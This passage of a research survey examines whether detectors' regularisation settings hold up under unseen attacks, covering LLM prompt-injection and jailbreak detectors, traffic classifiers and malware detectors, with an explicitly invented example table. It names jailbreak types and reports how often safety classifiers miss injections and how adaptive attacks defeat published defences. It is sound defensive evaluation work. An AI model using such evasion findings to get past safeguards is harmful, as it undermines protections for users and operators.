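| Setting shortcut features to zero, on Gemma only | +0.7 |

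Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts which dataset an input came from, using the detector's internal representation, and trains that representation to make the prediction fail. Fomin shortens the name to "adversarial training" in the abstract, but the method involves no adversarial inputs and is unrelated to the one Al-Dujaili and colleagues used for malware.

The second fix was to delete the directions that identify the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of email injections, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks, so a penalty that suppresses dataset shortcuts can also make attacks harder to detect.

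None of these experiments varies the strength of ordinary regularisation. Fomin trained the main classifier, a logistic regression, with a fixed L2 setting of $C = 1$, where a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. The software sums the loss over all training examples, so with about 100,000 prompts the penalty is weak compared with the loss. A useful sweep of $C$ would have to cover several powers of ten. According to a footnote, one sparse-feature classifier used $C = 0.1$ and other analyses of those features used $C = 1$, but their AUCs were averaged differently, so they can't be compared.

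A small neural network had a pooled AUC of 0.841 on new datasets, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression on the raw activations. Fomin trained the network only with 10% dropout, so these results do not show what effect dropout had. Fomin warns that the leave-one-dataset-out test does not measure robustness to an attacker who adapts to the detector.

### New jailbreak types from familiar sources

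Results look much better when the type of attack is new but its source is not. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used for classifying text. They excluded one jailbreak type from training at a time and measured how much of that type the detector caught:

| Type excluded from training | Share detected |
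| --- | --- |
| Character roleplay | 96% |
| Superior model | 100% |
| Sudo mode | 100% |
| Simulate jailbreaking | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

With random splits, in which every jailbreak type can appear in training, the detector caught 98.3% of jailbreaks on average. Testing on unseen types therefore seems to have lowered its detection rate by at most about six percentage points.

However, these types were probably less new to the detector than their names suggest. Superior model, sudo mode and simulate jailbreaking belong to the same broader group, so excluding one left two similar types in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled many of the prompts with their own type classifiers, which were a little over 80% accurate. If a classifier mislabelled an ethical appeal, that prompt could stay in the training data even when ethical appeals were meant to be excluded.

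The data sources also stayed the same. Most of the jailbreaks came from one collection, and jailbreaks in the combined data often mention OpenAI by name. A detector can learn wording like this from four types and use it to recognise the fifth. This may be useful while attackers keep using it, but it doesn't show that the detector recognises the intention behind a prompt.

Fomin ran a related test that excluded all the datasets in an attack category. For harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset missing to 44.6% with the whole category missing. For jailbreaks it fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%, and for indirect injections from 62.3% to 61.6%. In those two categories, a single new dataset was almost as difficult as a whole new category. The other study's results of 92% to 100% are therefore hard to generalise to jailbreaks collected elsewhere.

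### Calibration when the attacks change

Many applications treat a detector's score as a probability. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the inputs with a score of 0.2 are attacks. The usual measure of calibration error groups inputs by score, compares each group's average score with its share of attacks, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

Biswas tested three released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. For each, Biswas set the alarm threshold so that it would flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a set of direct injections, then kept that threshold for other data. These are the shares of attacks each detector missed:

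| Attack set | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct injection, used to set the threshold | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Indirect injection, harmful content | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Indirect injection, behaviour hijack | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreak | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Changing the attack did not always make detection harder. All three detectors missed far fewer jailbreaks than direct injections, probably because jailbreaks resemble the detectors' training data. But the thresholds did not keep false alarms at 1%. The detectors flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of the prompts in a fifth set, which contains only harmless prompts with words typical of injections.

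The standard calibration error can hide misses like these when attacks are rare. On the harmful indirect injections set, which contains 60 attacks among 838 inputs, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model had an error of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone. A detector that gave every input a score of 0 would have an error of 0.072 over all inputs and 1 over the attacks, so a low overall error does not show that a detector recognises any attacks.

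Biswas also measured how confidently the detectors miss attacks, by averaging one minus the score over the missed attacks. The result was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. However, the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so this measure must be high for any missed attack. For example, an attack that scores below a threshold of 0.004 must have a confidence above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds in many cases.

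A classifier can miss many attacks because it doesn't score them higher than harmless inputs, or because its threshold is too high. On behaviour-hijack injections, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.424, worse than guessing, so no threshold would have made it useful. A language model that Biswas prompted to act as a judge had an AUC of 0.909 on the same attacks but still missed 80.5% of them. It ranked most attacks above harmless documents, but the threshold was too high for its scores on this data.

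This matters when comparing training settings because stronger weight decay often pulls scores towards the middle of their range. That can change the miss rate at an old threshold even if the ranking of inputs stays the same. Biswas did not retrain the three detectors, so the study cannot show whether any training setting would improve their calibration when the attack changes.

### Flat solutions in network traffic

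An experiment on network traffic comes closer to testing regularisation. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *UniAlign*, trained two neural networks to classify traffic and kept one encryption scheme, Android version or day of attacks out of training at a time. One of the methods they compared, SWAD, averages the weights from a stretch of training in which the validation loss stays low and steady. The idea is that the average lies in a flat region of the loss. Average accuracy on the excluded data was:

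| Excluded data | First network, ordinary training | First network, SWAD | Second network, ordinary training | Second network, SWAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption scheme | 68.1% | 68.2% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| Android version | 65.5% | 65.6% | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| Day of attacks | 92.8% | 96.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

Averaging helped on new attack days and made little difference elsewhere. Each day has different kinds of attack, such as password guessing on one day and attempts to overload a server on another. Only this task involves detecting attacks, since the other two involve identifying websites and mobile applications.

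The gain on attack days is promising but uncertain. Accuracy for the first network varied by ±10.9 points with ordinary training, far more than the 3.2-point gain. Wang, Xie and colleagues also mixed 0.5% of the next day's attack traffic into each day to make the task easier, so the attacks were not completely new. The comparison includes no measurement of sharpness, so averaging may have helped only by smoothing out fluctuations between training passes.

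Their own method, UniAlign, penalises differences between the network's internal representations of traffic from different sources and uses label smoothing, which replaces targets of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values. UniAlign raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 points over ordinary training. A form of domain-adversarial training raised accuracy by 2.3 points on the attack days, a better result than Fomin got with prompts. However, it lowered the second network's accuracy on the other two tasks.

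### Testing malware detectors on later years

Malware changes as authors release new families and adapt old ones to new systems. A random split lets a detector train on samples from the same months as its test samples or later, which makes it look better than it would have been in use. In 2019, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed TESSERACT, a set of rules for avoiding this. The rules require researchers to train only on earlier samples, test on later ones, and keep the share of malware realistic.

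TESSERACT also introduced the area under time, or AUT, which averages a measure such as F1 over successive test periods. For scores $m_1, \dots, m_N$,

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\frac{m_t + m_{t+1}}{2}$$

A detector whose F1 falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5 has an AUT of 0.7, the same as one that stays at 0.7 throughout. Researchers therefore also need to look at the separate periods to see how fast a detector decays.

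Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, trained Android malware detectors on applications from 2014 and tested them on applications from 2015 to June 2025. One of their comparisons is T-stability, a 2022 method that limits the influence of features whose behaviour changes over time. Their own method, TIF, adds penalties to the training of a neural network. The table gives the AUT for selected test years:

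| Test year | Linear detector | Linear detector with T-stability | Neural network | Neural network with TIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 0.858 | 0.824 | 0.859 | 0.928 |
| 2018 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.794 |
| 2021 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.689 | 0.717 |
| 2025 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.616 | 0.654 |

T-stability slowed the decay. The linear detector that used it scored 3.4 points lower than the one that didn't in the first year, but 7.1 points higher by 2021. A developer who compared the two on data from 2014 or 2015 would probably have rejected the one with T-stability.

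Detection was better with TIF than without it in every year from 2015 to 2025, but the advantage shrank from 6.9 to 3.8 points. AUT fell by 27.4 points with TIF and 24.3 points without it. Zheng and colleagues say TIF also slows decay, but in these figures its benefit comes more from a higher starting point than from a slower decline.

One part of TIF does seem to help more as time passes. It divides the training year into months and multiplies the detector's output for each month $e$ by a number $s_e$, which starts at 1 and which training can adjust. It then penalises the squared gradient of that month's loss $R^e$ with respect to this number:

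$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \left\lVert \nabla_{s_e}\, R^e(s_e \cdot f_\theta) \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{at } s_e = 1$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of months and $f_\theta$ is the detector's output. The penalty is zero only if making the output slightly larger or smaller would not change any month's loss. A feature that is useful in January but misleading in June tends to violate this condition, so the penalty discourages the detector from relying on it. A random split does not have this effect because it mixes the months together.

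Zheng and colleagues tested the parts of TIF separately. In a network whose first training stage grouped similar samples within each month, adding the penalty changed AUT by −0.2 points in 2015, +1.1 in 2018, +2.4 in 2020 and +2.5 in 2023. But when the second stage also grouped samples across months, the penalty's benefit was largest in 2018, at 4.4 points, and almost gone by 2020. The penalty's effect on decay therefore depends on the rest of the training.

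Regularisation of this kind can also reduce the work of keeping a detector up to date. In a test covering 2015 to 2021, Zheng and colleagues updated a detector with 100 newly labelled samples whenever its monthly F1 fell below 0.90. The detector needed 65 updates with an existing method and 38 with TIF, which meant 2,700 fewer labels. The reduction could differ in practice, because an operator cannot know the true F1 without first labelling that month's samples.

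These penalties use the dates of the samples, which dropout and ordinary weight decay ignore. Zheng and colleagues' supplement also compares TIF with ordinary training plus standard regularisers, which is more directly relevant to a developer choosing regularisation settings. *SEED* tuned weight decay for detectors that learn month by month, but did not isolate its effect on how their performance declined over time. *ADAPT* (2025), which retrains malware detectors on their own confident predictions, regularises them by randomly altering training samples and blending pairs of them, but leaves a theoretical analysis of how these techniques affect performance under drift to future work.

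### Why regularisation can't replace new data

Some changes over time are impossible to learn from old samples. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) counts the features that keep their association with malware or benign software from the training data to the next test period, and subtracts the number that reverse it. When this difference fell, detection performance often fell too. Shrinking a feature's weight limits the damage if its association later reverses, but no penalty based on past data can identify in advance which associations will reverse.

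A change in class mix can also lower F1. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) found that Android malware classification got worse as the gap between training and testing grew, but benign applications made up 84.9% of one test period and 32.7% of another, which may explain part of the decline. *ADAPT* argues that drift increases missed malware more than false alarms, because malware changes faster than benign software. F1 combines both kinds of error, so it cannot show which one increased more.

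*REPLICANT* (2026) tested malware detectors under attack and over time. Adversarial training did little to slow the decline in their performance. On a scale from 0 to 100, average F1 over time was 26.7 with ordinary training and 29.5 with adversarial training. Active learning, in which analysts label selected new samples and the detector is retrained on them, raised the average to 49.8.

Benchmarks increasingly treat the two problems separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) uses a benchmark that trains detectors on 75,000 Android applications from 2017 to 2019 and has a separate track for drift, with four rounds of applications from 2020 to 2022. That track ranks detectors by AUT and, unlike the other two, sets no limit on false positives. A regularisation setting could therefore produce the top-ranked detector for drift while causing more false alarms than an operator would accept.

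## How to test whether a regularisation setting carries over

No published study seems to have chosen a malware detector's dropout rate, batch size or gradient noise on one kind of attack and then tested that choice on another. Such a study needs a claim precise enough to fail. A suitable one is that a setting the developer chose without attack B raises the detection rate under B, compared with a well-tuned baseline at the same false-positive rate. The gain is

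$$G_B = D_B(h_A) - D_B(h_0)$$

where $D_B(h)$ is the share of malware that detectors trained with setting $h$ still catch after attack B, averaged over several training runs. The developer picks $h_A$ by its results on other attacks and $h_0$ by its results on unmodified files. If $G_B$ is zero or negative, the setting did not carry over.

Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate prevents one from scoring higher just by flagging more inputs. The baseline needs as much tuning as the method it is compared with, because tuning alone can produce large gains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods meant to help image classifiers on new sources of data, searching 20 settings for each. No method's average accuracy across seven datasets exceeded that of ordinary training by more than one percentage point.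 On four standard datasets, the paper's ordinary training also had a higher average accuracy than the best published methods.

### Keeping the test attack out of the choice

The test needs three separate sets of files: training files for fitting the weights, validation files for choosing the settings and the alarm threshold, and test files for the final measurement only. A program and all its modified versions must stay in the same set, or the detector could recognise a test file from a near-copy in its training data.

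Test attacks need to be kept separate from training and tuning, just as test files do. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) tunes a malware detector on a validation set and keeps a fixed test set out of both training and the generation of adversarial samples. But it uses the same tool, MAB-malware, to modify malware for retraining and for testing. A good result would show that the detector works on new files modified by a familiar attack, which is a weaker claim than the one above.

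Attack B also stops being unseen if the developer uses it to choose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose link between colour and label changes from source to source, show how much this can matter. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every training source:

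| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation data from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one training source at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Validation data from the test source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimisation appears almost 12 points better when the validation data come from the test source, but this advantage disappears when they come from the training sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report the last row only for comparison and do not consider it a valid benchmark.

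The table also shows that choosing settings by leaving out one training source at a time gave much worse results than ordinary validation, even though it resembles the final test more closely. Choosing a malware detector's settings by their results on other attacks could likewise work less well than choosing them by their results on unmodified files. The gain $G_B$ compares these two approaches.

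Mistakes of this kind used to be common in security research. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences of the 2010s for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. In 73% of the papers, they found at least some data snooping, which means using information that would not be available in practice. They count tuning on test data as a separate pitfall and say that a strictly isolated validation set is enough to avoid it.

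### A design for a malware detector

Suppose a developer wants to choose training settings for a neural network that detects Windows malware. They could test a grid of dropout rates (0, 20, 50 and 80%), batch sizes (32, 256 and 2,048) and three levels of added gradient noise, including none. For the two larger batch sizes, they would try both the original learning rate and one raised in proportion to the batch size. With plain stochastic gradient descent, this helps to separate the effect of batch size from that of the noise scale. The grid has 60 settings, and training each with five random seeds gives 300 models. Training should continue until the validation loss stops improving, because an undertrained model could be mistaken for a robust one.

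The training files should all predate the test files, as the TESSERACT rules require. Malicious and benign files should also come from the same sources where possible, so that the classifier doesn't learn to tell them apart by source. When Arp and colleagues tested an Android detector with malware from Chinese markets, the address play.google.com was one of its five strongest signs of a benign application.

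The attacks belong in groups according to what they change. For Windows programs, the groups could be:

- data added to parts of the file that never run
- instructions replaced or moved without changing what the program does
- changes to the paths by which one part of the program calls another
- compression or encryption of the program's code

Grouping attacks by tool would make the test too easy, because two tools may make nearly the same changes. *REPLICANT* reports that adversarial training on a learned attack policy also protected malware detectors against an attack that optimises each file separately, and credits the variety of samples the policy produced. Its explanation suggests that both attacks search the same space of changes. Li and colleagues found no such transfer between pixel changes and rewritten programs. *Phantomware* (2026) also warns that detectors trained on adversarial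 samples learn the patterns of the attacks that produced them, and its results indicate that training on more varied attacks did not make detectors robust to broader kinds of future malware.

The developer then holds out one group at a time, much as Fomin did with datasets. For held-out group $g$, the chosen setting is the one with the best average detection rate on the validation files under the other three groups:

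$$h_g = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k \ne g} D_k^{\text{val}}(h), \qquad G_g = D_g^{\text{test}}(h_g) - D_g^{\text{test}}(h_0)$$

Training does not use the attacks, so the same 300 models can be used in all four rounds. Adversarial training would need new models for each round. Once the four gains are known, the developer may no longer change the grid, and every model is tested against an adaptive attack.

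### An invented example

The following figures are invented. They show the percentage of test malware that six settings might catch at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over seeds. For simplicity, they cover only one seen attack and one held-out attack.

| Setting | No attack | Seen attack | Held-out attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No dropout, batch size 256 | 93 | 52 | 41 |
| 20% dropout, batch size 256 | 95 | 58 | 47 |
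| 50% dropout, batch size 256 | 93 | 66 | 44 |
| 80% dropout, batch size 256 | 88 | 71 | 38 |
| 20% dropout, batch size 2,048 | 94 | 55 | 36 |
| 20% dropout, batch size 256, gradient noise | 93 | 61 | 50 |

The baseline is 20% dropout with a batch size of 256, the best setting when there is no attack. On the seen attack, 80% dropout beats the baseline by 13 points. On the held-out attack, it catches 38% and the baseline catches 47%, a loss of 9 points. Gradient noise would have been the best choice for the held-out attack, but you couldn't tell that from the first two columns of results.

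Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order under one attack predicts the order under the other. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. In the order of the table, the ranks are 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3 under the seen attack and 4, 2, 3, 5, 6, 1 under the held-out one. The squared differences $d_i^2$ add up to 30, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{6 \times 35} = 0.14$$

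A setting's success against the seen attack therefore barely predicts its success against the unseen one. But with only six settings, the correlation is very uncertain, and it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

In practice, the ranking of settings by robust accuracy can reverse almost completely from one attack to another. For the 15 learning rates that Zimmer and Karame tested on single image classifiers, the rank correlation between robust accuracy under their transfer attack and under their query attack works out at −0.93.

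### Sampling error, seeds and lucky settings

A detection rate measured on a sample of files differs by chance from the true rate. If a detector catches 60% of 1,000 independent attacked files, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} = 0.0155$$

or 1.55 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about three points either way. For the difference between two detectors tested on separate samples, the standard error is 2.2 points.

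Testing both detectors on the same original files usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the first detector catches 60 of the 1,000 attacked files that the second misses, the second catches 40 that the first misses, and they agree on the rest. Their detection rates differ by 2 percentage points. Only the 100 disagreements contribute to the standard error of that difference, which is about $\sqrt{100}/1000$, or 1 point.

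Choosing the best of many settings also tends to overstate its detection rate. Suppose 100 settings each have a true detection rate of 60% and are tested on 1,000 attacked files, with independent sampling errors. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of 1.55 points, and the highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best setting would therefore appear about $2.51 \times 1.55 = 3.9$ points better than it is. This is relevant to searches such as the one over 100 configurations for image classifiers, which also used 1,000 attacked images. When all settings are tested on the same files, their errors are usually correlated, which reduces the overestimate. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 2.7 points. Testing the chosen setting on fresh files removes the overestimate, but can't show whether the setting works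 against a different attack.

Variation between seeds comes on top, because the standard error above describes one finished model. A developer who recommends 50% dropout is making a claim about all the models that this setting might produce. Each seed leads to different starting weights, batches and dropped units, so some models are more robust than others. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, a result from one seed and 1,000 files has a total standard error of

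$$\sqrt{3^2 + 1.55^2} = 3.4 \text{ points}$$

Testing on ten times as many files would reduce the total random error only to 3.0 points, whereas averaging over five seeds would cut the part due to the seed from 3 points to 1.3. With one seed per setting, the best of 100 equally good settings would appear 8.5 points better than it is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore repeated their whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

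A lucky random seed can make a detector look better than it usually is. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. One of them, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, and its seed affects which ones it uses. MTK's developers released it with a fixed seed for each of four language models. Among about 50 seeds, the released one had the highest average AUC for three of the models and the second highest for the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why, but they recommend reporting results for several draws of the reference prompts.

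### Thresholds set on realistic benign data

The comparison also depends on the benign data used to set the threshold. Fomin and Biswas found that the same threshold may produce far more false alarms on other data.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 curated instructions, then measured the rate on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. For MTK, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%. They also tested a logistic regression on internal activations, similar to Fomin's detector and with the same L2 setting of $C = 1$. The detection rates are averages over twelve families of jailbreaks:

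| Language model | False positives on real prompts, curated threshold | Detection, curated threshold | Detection, threshold set on real prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The small calibration set explains only part of the excess, since with a set of 200 the rate would rarely exceed about 9% by chance. For MTK, thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts also produced fewer false alarms than thresholds set on curated prompts. At a stricter false-alarm target of 1%, none of the four kinds of internal detector caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average, although average AUCs reached 0.962.

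A small error in the threshold can change which setting looks better. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family of attacks at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. If two training settings differed only in where their thresholds fell within this range, one could catch 11.4% of the attacks and the other 100%. Researchers should therefore report the false-positive rate that each model reaches on separate benign data. They also need enough benign data. At a target rate of 0.1%, a threshold set using 10,000 benign files depends on only ten of them, and the true false-positive rate could easily be a third higher or lower than the target.

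Averages over attack families can hide losses in some of them. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts in the style of one attack family. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4% for that family and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the others. These results concern reference data rather than regularisation, but a training setting could also raise detection of some families while lowering it for others, so detection is best reported separately for each held-out group.

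### Failed attacks that look like robustness

An attack can fail because the detector is robust or because the attack was badly run. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that getting attack generators to work reliably was a recurring problem. If a generator crashes on a third of the files and the researcher counts those files as detected, the results will overstate the detector's robustness.

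It helps to run each attack first on a detector known to be weak. Li and colleagues reproduced MalGuise's published success against MalConv, so its low success against their image-based detector was not due to a faulty copy of the attack. They suggest that MalGuise's small changes barely affected their detector's scores, which left the attack's search with little guidance. A different search might use the same changes more effectively.

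Every model should face the same attack effort, measured in queries and restarts. The step size can differ, because models trained with different settings produce scores on different scales. The researcher should tune the attack for each setting, then plot the detection rate against effort. If the curve is still falling at the highest effort, the last point overstates robustness.

These curves can also reveal gradient masking. If a gradient attack still fails on many files with no limit on feature changes, that suggests masking. For classifiers that are still random when making predictions, the attack has to average over many random draws. The 300 models allow another check, since each can be a substitute target for the others. If files built against one model evade a second model that withstood a direct attack, the direct attack was too weak.

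The final score should count a file as detected only if the detector catches it after every attack in the group. Suppose a detector catches 80% of files after one attack and 70% after another. If the two attacks succeed on entirely different files, the detector catches only 50% against an attacker who can try both.

Comparing attack success alone can also make a poor detector look good. Testing only malware that every detector catches, as Li and colleagues did, is fairer but leaves out difficult samples. A simpler measure is the share of all malware that a detector still catches after the attack. If a detector catches 90% of malware and the attack succeeds on a fifth of that, it still catches 72%. If another catches 60% and the attack succeeds on only a tenth of that, it still catches 54%, which is worse despite the lower attack success rate.

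### Changes that leave the malware working

The modified file must still be a threat. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, describe three kinds of attack. Unconstrained attacks change a detector's input features freely, constrained attacks respect known rules about which combinations can occur, and problem-space attacks modify the actual program. They list four conditions for a realistic problem-space attack:

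- the attacker is able to make the change
- the program still does what it did before
- the result looks plausible to a person who inspects it
- the change survives any processing before classification

The researcher runs each modified program in an isolated environment, compares its behaviour with the original's and counts a broken program as a failed attack.

Testing with realistic attacks is slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.002 seconds per malware example for a standard gradient attack and 45.3 seconds for AIMED, which modifies real files. At AIMED's speed, attacking 1,000 files on each of 300 models would take 157 days on a single machine running one attack at a time. Real attackers have less to do because they need to evade only one detector. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), an automated attack on a hardened malware classifier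 took less than two minutes on average to produce each evasive variant.

An attack that takes less compute but produces unrealistic examples can replace a realistic attack only on some data. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained classifiers on unrealistic adversarial examples and tested them on realistic ones. The training protected botnet detectors well, but gave text classifiers only limited protection and malware classifiers none. For malware, the unrealistic changes pointed in different directions from the realistic ones and were much smaller relative to the distance between malicious and benign files.

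Their experiment concerns training, but the same mismatch could mislead someone comparing settings. A developer could run both attacks on perhaps 20 of the models and calculate the rank correlation between the results. If the correlation is low, testing fewer settings with the realistic attack is a better way to save computation than testing all of them with the faster one.

### Attackers who know the finished detector

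Testing on a held-out attack group shows whether protection extends to a new kind of change, but the attacker in that test may know little about the detector. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an adaptive attacker who has full access to the model where possible. When the test is of a regularisation setting, this attacker also knows the dropout rate, batch size and learning rate, and can train substitute models with the same values.

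Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks by taking the success rate of the most effective attack on each defence and averaging across defences. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones, so a fixed test can also rank defences wrongly.

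*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defences, uses adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence, and reports which defence it could not test this way within its budget. Researchers comparing training settings could likewise report which settings they could not test adaptively, because a missing result is less misleading than a high score against an attack that was not adapted to the detector.

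Anyone who uses the results of the adaptive attack to choose a new setting would need to test that setting with a different attack. A setting that passes the held-out test and fails the adaptive one could still be useful against criminals who reuse common tools, but not against someone who studies this particular detector.

### What a finite set of attacks can establish

One objection to this procedure is that no finite set of attacks represents all future ones. The four groups contain thousands of modified files but only four kinds of change. Even if future kinds were drawn at random from the same pool, beating the baseline in all four groups would show, with 95% confidence, only that the setting wins for more than 47% of kinds. Future kinds won't be random draws either, because attackers look for changes that the detector handles badly.

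The objection is correct about any claim that a setting protects against unseen attacks in general. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a setting improved detection under particular attacks that didn't influence its choice. The test can't certify that a setting is good, but it can expose a bad one, because a single large drop in detection on a held-out group is enough to refute the general claim.

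Certificates avoid the problem of sampling attacks because they cover every change in a stated set, including changes nobody has tried. For randomised ablation, the set contains all changes to a limited number of features, and for a monotone detector it contains any number of additions. But it remains uncertain whether real attackers will stay within the set. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* therefore tests its classifiers on both synthetic noise and working variants from PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites programs. It would also be useful to measure the share of realistic variants that fall inside the certified set, because the guarantee has little practical value if that share is small.

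For linear detectors, a developer can compare regularisation settings without running any attack. Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 manifest entries to an Android application, and each entry switches on one feature. To find the lowest score the attacker can reach, the developer looks at the permitted features that the application lacks and adds their 20 most negative weights to the original score, or all the negative weights if there are fewer than 20. Calculating this for every malicious test file gives the exact detection rate under the worst possible additions. The developer could repeat this for each dropout rate and weight penalty, at equal false-positive rates. The results would hold however the attacker chose the entries, but would not cover an attacker who adds more than 20 or hides an existing feature.
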